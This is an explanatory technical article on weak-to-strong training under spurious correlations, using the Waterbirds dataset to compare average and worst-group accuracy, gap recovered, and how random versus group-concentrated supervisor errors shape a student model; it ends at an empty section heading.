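# Spurious correlations and minority groups in weak-to-strong training

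## What weak-to-strong training is, and what a spurious feature does to it

Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable machine-learning model a task using labels that a less capable model produced. A label is the answer that goes with an input, such as "waterbird" for a photograph of a gull. The less capable model is the weak supervisor, and the more capable one is the student. Many papers call the supervisor the teacher and its labels pseudolabels. Both models are pretrained, meaning they have already learned general patterns from a large body of text or images. Researchers then fine-tune them, or train them further, on the specific task.

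The student often becomes better at the task than its supervisor, the model that supplied its labels. How much better depends a good deal on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Some mistakes come from a spurious feature, a property of the input that correlates with the true label in most of the data but does not determine it. For example, most photographs of gulls include water, so a model can do well at finding seabirds by detecting water. A supervisor that does this will consistently mislabel gulls on lawns, and the student will learn from labels that reflect the shortcut.

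### The three steps

Researchers first fine-tune the weak supervisor on a small set of examples with true labels. The supervisor then labels a larger set of unlabeled examples, and researchers fine-tune the student on these weak labels, including the wrong ones. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) train the supervisor only on the labeled set and the student only on the unlabeled one, and they keep the supervisor fixed while the student learns.

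Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed weak-to-strong training in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023) as a model of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers commonly steer language models by reinforcing the behavior that human raters score highly. This works only if the raters can tell good behavior from bad, but a person cannot reliably check a million lines of complicated code. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), says that researchers could not yet study this problem directly. The experiments therefore use a small model in place of the person and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

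For the language tasks, the team split each data set in half, fine-tuned the supervisor on one half and used its predictions on the other half as weak labels. Questions that shared a passage stayed in the same half, so the supervisor did not label examples closely related to those it was trained on. The team also fine-tuned a copy of the student model on true labels. That copy's score is the strong ceiling, the best result one could reasonably hope to reach with weak labels.

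Students beat their supervisors in virtually every pairing. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling. It recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. An experiment with images gave a similar result. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled photographs for a student built on DINO, a much stronger vision model that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the student 64.2%, and the same student trained on true labels 74.9%.

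It is not obvious that a student should outperform its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that reaches 75% after training on the labels of a supervisor with 70%. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already given the student most of what the task requires, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task is meant.

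There is an equally good argument for the opposite result. Fine-tuning trains the student to match the weak labels, including their errors. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would reproduce the supervisor and gain nothing. In practice it trains briefly on limited data and fits the labels imperfectly, which leaves room for improvement. But if the supervisor's errors follow a simple pattern, such as one produced by a spurious feature, the student can learn it quickly. Burns and colleagues name this danger and compare their problem to removing bias from training data, with the added difficulty that nobody knows in advance what the bias is.

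Weak-to-strong methods have improved quickly but unevenly since 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand on a data set of chat preferences and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Their team of AI agents reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to a production-scale model, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that such methods exploit structure specific to the data and models on which the agents found them. A spurious feature is structure of that kind, so its effect is worth studying in a case where every image's group is known.

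### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds image set for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

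The bird is the core feature, the property that determines the true label in every image. The background is the spurious feature. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) write the label as *y* and the spurious attribute as *a*, each equal to 1 or −1. The majority group consists of inputs where the background matches the bird (*a* = *y*), and the minority group consists of inputs where it doesn't (*a* = −*y*). Each group has two parts, one for each kind of bird. The counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

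| Bird | Background | Training images | Share | Group | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Majority | Right |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Majority | Right |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 3.8% | Minority | Wrong |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 1.2% | Minority | Wrong |

The set has 4,795 training images, of which 240 belong to the minority. The minority share is therefore 240/4,795, or 5%.

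Suppose a supervisor uses only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. It labels 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%, but gets every minority image wrong. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would think it a good classifier. In the test set, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues placed half of each kind of bird on each background, so the same supervisor would be right on exactly half of the 5,794 images.

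Real models fall between this extreme and a classifier that uses the bird alone. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, with true labels. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, and 60.0% in the worst group. After a single pass through the training images, the same kind of network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group. The length of training alone can therefore greatly change how much a model relies on the background.

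### Copying, amplifying and dropping

Suppose the student's images have the same composition as the training set and are labeled by the supervisor that uses only the background. It mislabels exactly the 240 minority images. A student that learned to name the background would agree with every weak label, while one that learned to name the bird would agree with 95% of them, so the labels favor the wrong rule. If the student still learns to go by the bird, the reason must be what it gained from pretraining or how briefly it trained.

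The outcome shows in the minority group, where the two rules give different answers. Compare the errors of supervisor and student on the same minority inputs, scored against the true labels:

- The student **copies** the reliance if it makes the same errors as the supervisor.
- The student **amplifies** the reliance if it makes more errors than the supervisor.
- The student **drops** the reliance if it makes fewer errors than the supervisor.

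The differences between copying, amplifying and dropping a spurious feature are visible when the supervisor relies on it only partly. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 96 of 240 minority images. A student that is wrong on the same 96 copies the reliance, one that is wrong on 150 amplifies it, and one that is wrong on 30 drops it. If the majority results stay the same, the amplifying student's overall accuracy is only 1.1 percentage points below the supervisor's, and the dropping student's is 1.4 points above it. Because overall accuracy changes so little even when minority accuracy changes a lot, studies also report the accuracy of the worst group.

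The three terms compare the student with its supervisor, so a student may drop the reliance and still be wrong on most of the minority. If the supervisor already fails on every minority input, the student cannot amplify the reliance. The terms are also defined by errors, whatever their cause. A student that recognizes birds better in general will make fewer errors in both groups, and one that has learned the task badly will make more in both. We can distinguish these cases from a change in how much the student uses the background only by also checking its errors on the majority group.

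If the training procedure worked exactly as specified, the student would copy the supervisor's errors. The argument from pretraining implies that the student would drop them, and there is some evidence that students do not absorb all of them. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so some imitation had taken place, but larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. However, those were the ordinary mistakes of small language models, and the experiment did not sort them by group.

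Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues give a reason to expect amplification in some cases. They trained classifiers of increasing size on Waterbirds with true labels, giving extra weight to the small groups. A small model had an error of 26.6% in its worst group. Models large enough to fit every training image had at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower. The researchers propose that a large model can fit the data in more than one way and tends toward the way that requires it to memorize the fewest examples. When the majority is large and the spurious feature is easy to detect, the model can memorize fewer examples by using that feature and memorizing only the exceptions. In a simulation with 3,000 data points, 90% of them in the majority, the harm from larger size disappeared once the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise.

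The same reasoning can be applied to weak labels by counting exceptions. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 96 of 240 minority images and right on everything else. The rule "name the bird" then has 96 exceptions among the weak labels, and the rule "name the background" has 144. A student that learned the background rule would memorize the 144 correct minority labels and then fail on nearly every new minority image, far more often than its supervisor. If the supervisor is wrong on more than half of the minority images, the background rule has fewer exceptions. These counts leave out how easily a student detects birds and backgrounds, which depends on its pretraining. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues compared models of different sizes, whereas a student in weak-to-strong training also has better features than its supervisor.

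### Where the spurious feature enters

Liu and colleagues identify two data sets through which a spurious feature can reach the student. One is the supervisor's labeled data, whose minority share they write as η_ℓ. If few of those examples contradict the shortcut, training does little to steer the supervisor away from it, and the supervisor's weak labels pass it on to the student.

The other is the student's unlabeled data, with minority share η_u. The feature can do harm here even when every weak label is correct. Suppose a supervisor uses only the bird to label a set like the Waterbirds training images, where the correct label matches the background in 95% of images. The student can then learn to rely on the background even though the supervisor did not, which counts as amplification. If the supervisor instead uses only the background, balancing the unlabeled set (η_u at one half) raises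 the share of wrong weak labels from 5% to 50%. Adding minority images therefore does not help by itself. In the theory of Liu and colleagues, the student's gain depends on the mismatch between the two shares.

Researchers often have little control over either share. Liu and colleagues mention medical labels skewed toward certain patients or imaging devices, legal data dominated by some jurisdictions, and driving data from a narrow range of weather. The supervisor's labeled set is usually fixed by the time weak-to-strong training begins, but the unlabeled set is easier to change, at least while someone is still collecting it.

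Spurious features also turn up in carefully cleaned data. Wen and colleagues balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty in a set of coding problems, so that a model could not guess the label from the difficulty. But the solutions came from several language models, and the researchers' AI agents grouped them by model and worked out which models were more often right. In a set of mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the correct one. The source model and the frequency of an answer correlate with the true label in these sets without determining it, much as water does with waterbirds.

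Pretraining is a third way for spurious correlations to enter both the supervisor and the student, because it determines which features each model can easily detect before fine-tuning starts. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the task of telling cows, usually photographed in pastures, from camels, usually photographed in deserts. A strong model that learned the animals' habitats in pretraining can represent a typical picture simply, as an animal in its usual surroundings. A weaker model without that knowledge needs a more roundabout way to tell typical pictures from unusual ones, such as counting how often each combination of animal and setting occurs. Their theory assumes that the student's representation separates the animal from the setting more than the supervisor's does, and that this makes the student more robust.

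That assumption favors the student, and it may not hold. The same pretraining that helps a student ignore the background could also teach it that camels live in deserts, which would make the background easier to use as a clue. Researchers can count the groups in the labeled and unlabeled sets, as in the Waterbirds table, but they seldom have such counts for a model's pretraining images or text.

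## Average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gain over the supervisor

A student's score depends on the groups researchers choose for the test set. If the student is more accurate than its supervisor on the majority group but less accurate on the minority group, the proportion of each group in the test set can determine which of them has the higher average accuracy. To interpret a published result, a reader needs to know which inputs the researchers tested on and whether they computed average or worst-group accuracy.

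### The measures

The simplest measure is accuracy within one group. Let A_maj be the share of majority test inputs that a model labels correctly, and A_min the same share for the minority. A_min is the model's minority accuracy, which some papers call bias-conflicting accuracy. Average accuracy is the share of correct labels over the whole test set. If a fraction η_t of the test inputs belongs to the minority, then

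average accuracy = (1 − η_t) × A_maj + η_t × A_min

A small minority barely moves this average, which is the reason *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) gives for using worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group it is lowest:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of A_g

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, lists it as the most common measure of robustness to them.

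Weak-to-strong studies then compare the student with its supervisor and with the strong ceiling:

weak-to-strong gain = student − supervisor

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

Burns and colleagues introduced gap recovered with a diagram, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula. Gap recovered is 0 when the student matches the supervisor, 1 when it reaches the ceiling, and negative when it does worse than the supervisor. Researchers can compute it from any of the accuracies above, as long as they use the same one for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling. Liu and colleagues' theory uses squared error instead of accuracy, so the gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's.

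A student can recover the whole gap and still rely on the spurious feature, because the strong ceiling may rely on it too. For example, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a Waterbirds network on true labels, and it mislabeled 40% of its worst group. A student that only matched this network would do the same.

The formula also gives misleading results when the ceiling is below the supervisor. This can happen in the minority group if the supervisor learned from balanced data and the student's images are skewed. Suppose the supervisor scores 75% on the minority group, the ceiling 60% and the student 55%. The gap recovered is then −20/−15, or 133%, even though the student did worse than both the supervisor and the ceiling.

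*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines an "outperforming ratio" to test whether the supervisor was worth using. The ratio is the error of a strong model trained directly on the small labeled set, divided by the error of the student. Both errors exclude the part caused by label noise, which no model can avoid. If the ratio is below 1, developers would do better to fine-tune the strong model on the labeled set and skip the weak labels. This can happen even when the student recovers much of the gap.

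### When the worst group is not the minority

A model may be less accurate on one part of the Waterbirds minority than on the other. If it is right on 90% of the landbirds on water and 60% of the waterbirds on land, its worst-group accuracy is 60%. Its minority accuracy is 83% when the two parts appear in the same proportions as in the training set (184 to 56), and 75% when they appear equally often.

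The worst group can even be in the majority. In one experiment, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made their network concentrate so strongly on small groups that it got better on waterbirds on land but worse on landbirds on land, the largest group. This can happen because the worst group depends on the model as well as the data, while the data alone determine which inputs are in the minority.

Liu and colleagues treat worst-group accuracy on real images as equivalent to the case η_t = 1 when they compare their experiments with their theory. In the theory, that case gives the error on the minority as a whole. The match is exact only if the model does equally badly on both parts of the minority and no worse on any other group.

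The supervisor and the student can also have different worst groups, since they learn from different data and start from different pretrained features. Suppose the supervisor scores 50% on waterbirds on land and 70% on landbirds on water, while the student scores 75% and 60%. Worst-group accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but the student is 10 points worse than its supervisor on landbirds on water, a loss that appears only when the gain is computed separately for each group.

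### One student on four test sets

Suppose 5% of the data is in the minority group. The supervisor is right on 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority, the student on 95% and 50%, and the strong ceiling on 98% and 80%. The student is more accurate than its supervisor on the majority, but it relies more heavily on the spurious feature.

| Test set | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | Gain (points) | Gap recovered |
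|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority only (η_t = 0) | 90.0% | 95.0% | 98.0% | +5.0 | 62.5% |
| Natural mixture (η_t = 0.05) | 88.5% | 92.75% | 97.1% | +4.25 | 49% |
| Group-balanced (η_t = 0.5) | 75.0% | 72.5% | 89.0% | −2.5 | −18% |
| Minority only (η_t = 1) | 60.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% | −10.0 | −50% |

On the natural mixture, this student looks like a typical success because it recovers about half of the gap, but on a group-balanced test set it does worse than its supervisor. Its gain over the supervisor is 5 − 15η_t points, where η_t is the minority share of the test data, so it beats the supervisor only when that share is below a third.

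Adding minority examples to the test set lowers gap recovered by more than their share alone would suggest. On a mixed test set, gap recovered is a weighted average of 62.5% for the majority and −50% for the minority. Each group's weight is its share of the test data multiplied by its distance from supervisor to ceiling, which is 20 points for the minority and 8 for the majority. The minority therefore has 12% of the weight on the natural mixture and 71% on the balanced set.

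The right test set depends on the question. Accuracy on the natural mixture shows how often users would meet errors if future inputs resembled the training data. Comparing minority-group with majority-group accuracy shows whether the student has come to rely more on the shortcut. A balanced set weights the two groups equally, so it matches actual use only where half of the inputs contradict the shortcut.

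### Averages and percentages in published results

Published studies use "average accuracy" for different weightings of the groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues test on images balanced across backgrounds but weight each group by its share of the skewed training set. Liu and colleagues also test on balanced images but report the plain average, which gives the minority half of the weight. A classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% by the first convention and 50% by the second. *Compositional Risk Minimization* uses a clearer name, "group-balanced accuracy", for the average that counts every group equally.

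The test sets that Burns and colleagues used for their language tasks contain equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. The groups can still be unbalanced. For example, if a test set has as many waterbirds as landbirds, and 95% of each appear on the matching background, only 5% of the examples belong to minority groups. Burns and colleagues also summarize their 22 language tasks by the median, which can stay the same even if the student does much worse on a few of them.

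Relative improvements can also mislead. Liu and colleagues report the benefit of a retraining method as "relative improvement (%)", which is the increase divided by the score before retraining. In one setting on Waterbirds, the mean relative improvement in worst-group accuracy was 32.15%. For a student that started at 50%, this would be an increase of 16 percentage points, to 66%. A 10-point increase counts as a 50% improvement from a score of 20% but 12.5% from a score of 80%, so a mean over several pairs of models gives the most weight to those that started lowest. A reader cannot convert such a mean into points without the starting scores. When Liu and colleagues remove parts of the method to see how much each one matters, they report the differences in percentage points, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

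### Sampling error

Accuracy measured on a test set differs by chance from the accuracy the model would have on unlimited data of the same kind. For a true accuracy *p* and *n* test inputs, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Liu and colleagues have 198 test images per group in BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which age and gender are correlated. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or about 2.8 points, so the measured accuracy could easily be 5 points too high or too low. The standard error is 2.5 points with the 250 images per group in their set of cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes, and 1.9 points with the 451 per group in their Waterbirds test set. They sometimes set aside a fifth of the test images to choose training settings, which would raise the standard error for BFFHQ to 3.2 points.

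Researchers balance their test sets to get much better estimates for the small groups. If the 1,804 Waterbirds test images followed the natural mixture, only about 21 would show waterbirds on land, and the standard error for that group would be 8.7 points. With a balanced set, researchers can still compute the average accuracy for any other mixture by reweighting the groups.

The gain is a difference between two models on the same images, so its error depends on the images that only one of them gets right. If only the student is right on 20 of 198 images and only the supervisor is right on 10, the gain is 5.1 points with a standard error of 2.7, which is weak evidence of any improvement. With a ceiling 20 points above the supervisor, the standard error of the gap recovered is about 14 percentage points, before counting the error in the ceiling itself. Liu and colleagues average the gain over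 as many as ten pairs of models, which reduces the noise from any one pair, but they test every pair on the same images.

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy figures. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups, and each group has 198 test images, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 77% on average. With 20 such groups it will be about 75%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) introduces image sets that combine 20 subjects with 20 visual styles, for up to 400 groups in each set. The paper proposes "top-M" worst-group accuracy, which takes the M worst groups together instead of relying on a single one. When there were many groups, choosing training settings by this measure led to better final worst-group accuracy than choosing them by worst-group accuracy itself.

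### Worst-group accuracy as a target

Worst-group accuracy became a common target through the work of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues on distributionally robust optimization. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss (the penalty for errors) on the training data, while this method minimizes the loss on the least favorable of a set of possible test distributions. Their set consisted of all possible mixtures of groups named in advance. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses in its groups, so it is highest when the mixture contains only the worst group. Similarly, a model's average accuracy on any mixture of these groups is at least its worst-group accuracy, which is a useful guarantee for developers who do not know where their model will be used.

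Worst-group accuracy also shows failures that the average hides. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a standard network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender is the spurious feature. On new images, it scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group, although it scored at least 99.9% in every group on the training images.

However, raising worst-group accuracy can lower average accuracy. With both methods tuned on Waterbirds, robust training reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy and 93.5% average accuracy on the natural mixture, compared with 63.7% and 97.0% for ordinary training. The robust model made about twice as many errors overall. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error in the rare group is and how likely that group is to become common.

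Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which are expensive to collect. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a training method that needs no group labels for the training data, but the researchers still used a small validation set with group labels to choose their settings. Even with labels, a rare group may have too few examples for a precise estimate. For a dataset of online comments in the benchmark *WILDS* (2020), researchers merged some demographic groups and tripled the size of the test set to estimate worst-group accuracy more precisely. They left out comments that mention psychiatric or mental illness because there were too few, although earlier models had seemed to do better on that group than on others.

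Group labels do not have to be perfect. In the hair-color task, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Robust training still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. But lipstick worked because it is closely related to gender, and the researchers knew to look for such an attribute.

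Nobody could label some spurious features, even approximately. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) mentions patterns in an image's frequencies that a network can use but people cannot see. Since nobody knows a weak supervisor's biases in advance, a student with high accuracy in every labeled group may still have copied one of its supervisor's errors in a group that nobody thought to label.

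## Random errors and errors concentrated in one group

Two supervisors with the same overall accuracy can train very different students. If a supervisor makes its mistakes at random, the correct label is still the most common one for every kind of input, and a student with enough data can average out the mistakes. If it makes most of its mistakes in the minority group, the wrong label may be the most common one there, and more data then only makes the student more likely to learn it.

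### Learning the most common label

Suppose a supervisor mislabels each image with 45% probability, regardless of the bird or background. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land, has 56 images. Wrong labels will outnumber right ones in that group about one time in five. With 5,600 such images, this would practically never happen. Random errors can therefore harm a small group when data are scarce, but the harm disappears as data accumulate.

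Now let the supervisor's accuracy be *a* in the majority group and *b* in the minority group, with *a* > *b*. Let π be the minority share of the student's unlabeled images, which Liu and colleagues write as η_u. I assume this share is the same among waterbirds and landbirds, as it nearly is in the Waterbirds dataset. What the student learns depends on the features it uses.

A student that sees only the bird cannot tell the two groups apart, so it pools their labels. For each kind of bird, the share of correct labels is

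(1 − π)*a* + π*b*

The student learns the right name if this share is above 1/2, which is the same as

π < (*a* − 1/2) / (*a* − *b*)

If the supervisor is right on more than half of the minority, the right-hand side is greater than 1 and the condition always holds.

A student that sees both the bird and the background can learn a separate label for each combination. The share of correct labels in the minority is *b*, regardless of the minority's size, so this student gets the whole minority wrong whenever *b* is below 1/2.

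If *a* = 0.97, *b* = 0.40 and π = 0.05, then 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.40, or 94.15%, of the labels are correct. With the same *a* and *b*, the pooling student would succeed at any minority share up to 82%.

| | Majority | Minority | Natural mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 97% | 40% | 94.15% |
| Student that sees only the bird | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Student that sees bird and background | 100% | 0% | 95% |

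The student that separates the groups relies on the background even more than its supervisor does, and it gives exactly the same answers as a student that labels the background and ignores the bird. Its accuracy on the natural mixture is still 0.85 points higher than the supervisor's. If the supervisor had made errors at the same 5.85% rate in each group, both students would be right on every example.

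If the supervisor is wrong on the whole minority (*b* = 0) and still right on 97% of the majority, the separating student also fails on the whole minority. The pooling student succeeds as long as π is below 0.47/0.97, or about 0.485. Above that, most of the labels for each bird are wrong, and the student learns the wrong name for both. Balancing the groups, a common remedy when the labels are true, raises π to 0.5 and so makes the pooling student fail.

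It therefore matters a great deal to a student that uses both features whether the supervisor's accuracy in the minority group is above or below 50%. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues was far below 50% in its worst group after one pass through the images, but above 50% at the end of training. Such a student would get that whole group wrong if it learned from the network's labels after the first pass, but would correct the network's errors there if it learned from the labels at the end of training.

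These results assume unlimited data, a student that learns the most common label for each kind of input it can distinguish, and unpredictable errors within each group. Suppose the supervisor mislabels waterbirds on land only when they are small, and the student can also detect size. The student then learns the right label for the large ones and the wrong label for the small ones, copying the supervisor's errors. The same weak labels can therefore lead a student to drop, amplify or copy the errors, depending on what it can detect. Real students fall between these cases because they use some features more readily than others and train for a limited time.

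### Errors the student can imitate

Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training students on labels that were equally accurate but had different error patterns. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a GPT-4-family model computes for science questions. The supervisor used only the first *k* features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor perfectly. Trained on the supervisor's labels, the student was only slightly more accurate than the supervisor and agreed with it much more often than the supervisor was right. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

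They also combined the two, adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student reached roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had without the noise, because it averaged away the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted true labels on several language tasks, matching a weak model's error rate each time. They flipped labels in five ways: at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest questions, on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident, and on those where it was most confidently correct. How much of the gap the students recovered varied widely. Flipping the longest questions amounts to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, with long questions as the minority group, and length is easy for a language model to detect. The students overfitted to these errors much faster than to a weak model's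 errors, which they began to copy only after improving at first. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, the question included the supervisor's answer as somebody's opinion, so a student could match every weak label by repeating it. The performance gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. Burns and colleagues consider random errors a poor model of the real problem because people's errors are not random and a very capable model may be good at predicting them.

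Later work has mostly supported the distinction. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove gains for students that cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional ones. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find that a student is more likely to beat its supervisor when it approximates the supervisor's average prediction. Random errors cancel in that average, but consistent errors remain. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) gives a similar result for linear regression, where the student filters out much of the supervisor's random variation but inherits the supervisor's error one for one in the directions it learns. The student is also limited by whatever the supervisor cannot represent.

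*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) gives a theoretical counterpart to the timing that Burns and colleagues observed. It analyzes a two-layer student that learns from a linear supervisor. When data are abundant, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can undo the correction.

Models can tolerate far more random error when a question has many possible answers. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), researchers trained a model on problems with numbers of up to 10 digits and then, over eight rounds, on its own answers to problems with up to 18 digits. They next trained it on 19-digit problems with some of the labels replaced at random, and its performance held up even when 80% were corrupted. The derivation above suggests that this is because random wrong answers are spread over many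 possibilities, so the right answer can be the most common one even if it appears only a fifth of the time. The model's own wrong answers did more damage than random ones when the labels were similarly accurate, presumably because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

Some evidence also comes from demonstrations written by people. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned on unreliable demonstrations became more reliable than the demonstrations but still imitated their errors. It cites programming assistants that learned to reproduce common human bugs.

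### Errors concentrated in real and simulated groups

The most direct test of the 50% threshold comes from Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. They flipped labels only in the minority groups of Waterbirds. One of the methods they tested corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbors, the images that a network represents most similarly. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.1% with 10% of the minority labels flipped and 7.5% with 60% flipped (*b* = 0.40).

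At that point only about 144 of the 4,795 training labels, or 3%, were wrong. In a separate test, Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of all the labels at random, and the same method still scored 82.4%. The fall at 3% is what one would expect if neighbors in the minority group mostly have wrong labels, although images with the same background may also have outvoted the correct ones.

The researchers' own method scored 78.3% at 60% minority noise. It gives more weight to training images that resemble a small reference set of correctly labeled minority images. The method thus used true labels for exactly the cases that the noisy labels got wrong, labels that a weak supervisor does not provide.

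Random errors also did harm in these experiments. Flipping 30% of all labels reduced the worst-group accuracy of the robust training method of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues on Waterbirds from 90.6% to 52.2%. Many such methods concentrate on examples that contradict the shortcut, which here is the background. At this noise level, about 1,367 majority images appear to contradict the background because their labels were flipped, and only 168 minority images still have the right label, so about nine in ten of the apparent exceptions are mislabeled.

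Errors in the group labels have a similar effect. If 10% of the background labels in a set like Waterbirds are wrong, 14% of the images will seem to be in the minority, and only a third of those will really belong to it. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, prove for a simplified model that giving extra weight to small groups helps less and less as these errors become more common. When half of the background labels are wrong, the extra weight gives no improvement over ordinary training.

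Group-dependent errors also arise without anyone adding them. In programmatic weak supervision, researchers write simple rules that each guess a label and combine the guesses. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that judges loan applicants by a credit-score threshold. The rule may work well for most applicants and badly for immigrants, who have had less time to build credit. In a census data set often used in fairness research, one of the paper's rules was 90–100% accurate in one group and 60–70% accurate in another.

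Shin and colleagues then compared classifiers trained on true labels with classifiers trained on the combined guesses. On a set of online comments, accuracy was 89.3% with true labels and 85.4% with the combined guesses. The gap between two groups in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 9.1 to 54.6 points. Giving inputs in the less accurate group the labels of similar inputs in the other group reduced this gap to less than 5 points. But the F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments caught with the share of flagged comments that are toxic, fell from 0.223 to 0.070 or less. A classifier that catches few toxic comments in either group will also have a small gap between them.

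In their theory, a rule's accuracy approaches 50%, or random guessing, as a group moves further from the inputs the rule was designed for. Both students in the derivation would still learn the right answer from many examples if accuracy were a little above 50%. But a spurious feature like the one in Waterbirds points to the wrong answer in the minority group, so it can push the supervisor's accuracy there well below 50%.

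Groups may not benefit equally when a model learns from imperfect labels. In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a small labeled set and on unlabeled data that it labels itself. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) measures the result with a "benefit ratio", which is the gap recovered for each group separately. Its upper bound on the final error combines the error rate of the supplied labels, the uncertainty of those labels, and a third term, the only one that shrinks as the number of examples grows. A group can therefore end up worse off if its labels are wrong often enough to outweigh the benefit of more examples.

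Their experiments found this pattern in images and text. On a standard set of small photographs, accuracy for automobiles started high and rose, while accuracy for dogs started low and in one setting fell. Among comments grouped by toxicity and the race mentioned, benefit ratios ranged from −14% to 29% and were negative for three of the eight groups. When the researchers balanced both the labeled and the unlabeled comments and doubled the labeled set to 800, all eight ratios became positive, between 4% and 25%. The ratios for single groups varied considerably between settings, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one of them. Some groups were also simply harder to classify than others, and the same model was both supervisor and student, so the student had no better pretraining to help it correct the labels.

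Weak labels are also a poor basis for checking the student. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, construct an example in which a quarter of one group's labels are wrong. A classifier appears to find 50% of the positive cases in both groups when judged by the recorded labels, but it finds 50% in one group and 67% in the other when judged by the true labels. In an experiment with census data, they flipped 30% of the women's labels and then required the classifier to find positive cases at equal rates for men and women. Accuracy for men fell from 80.4% to 73.0%, even though none of the men's labels had been changed.

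The same problem affects the choice between the two students in the derivation. The student that fails on every minority image agrees with 95.15% of the weak labels, while the student that is right everywhere agrees with 94.15%. A researcher who compared them on held-out weak labels would choose the wrong one. Checking agreement by group would make the wrong choice look even better, since the failing student agrees with 60% of the weak labels on minority images and the correct student with only 40%.

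### How true labels correct a shortcut

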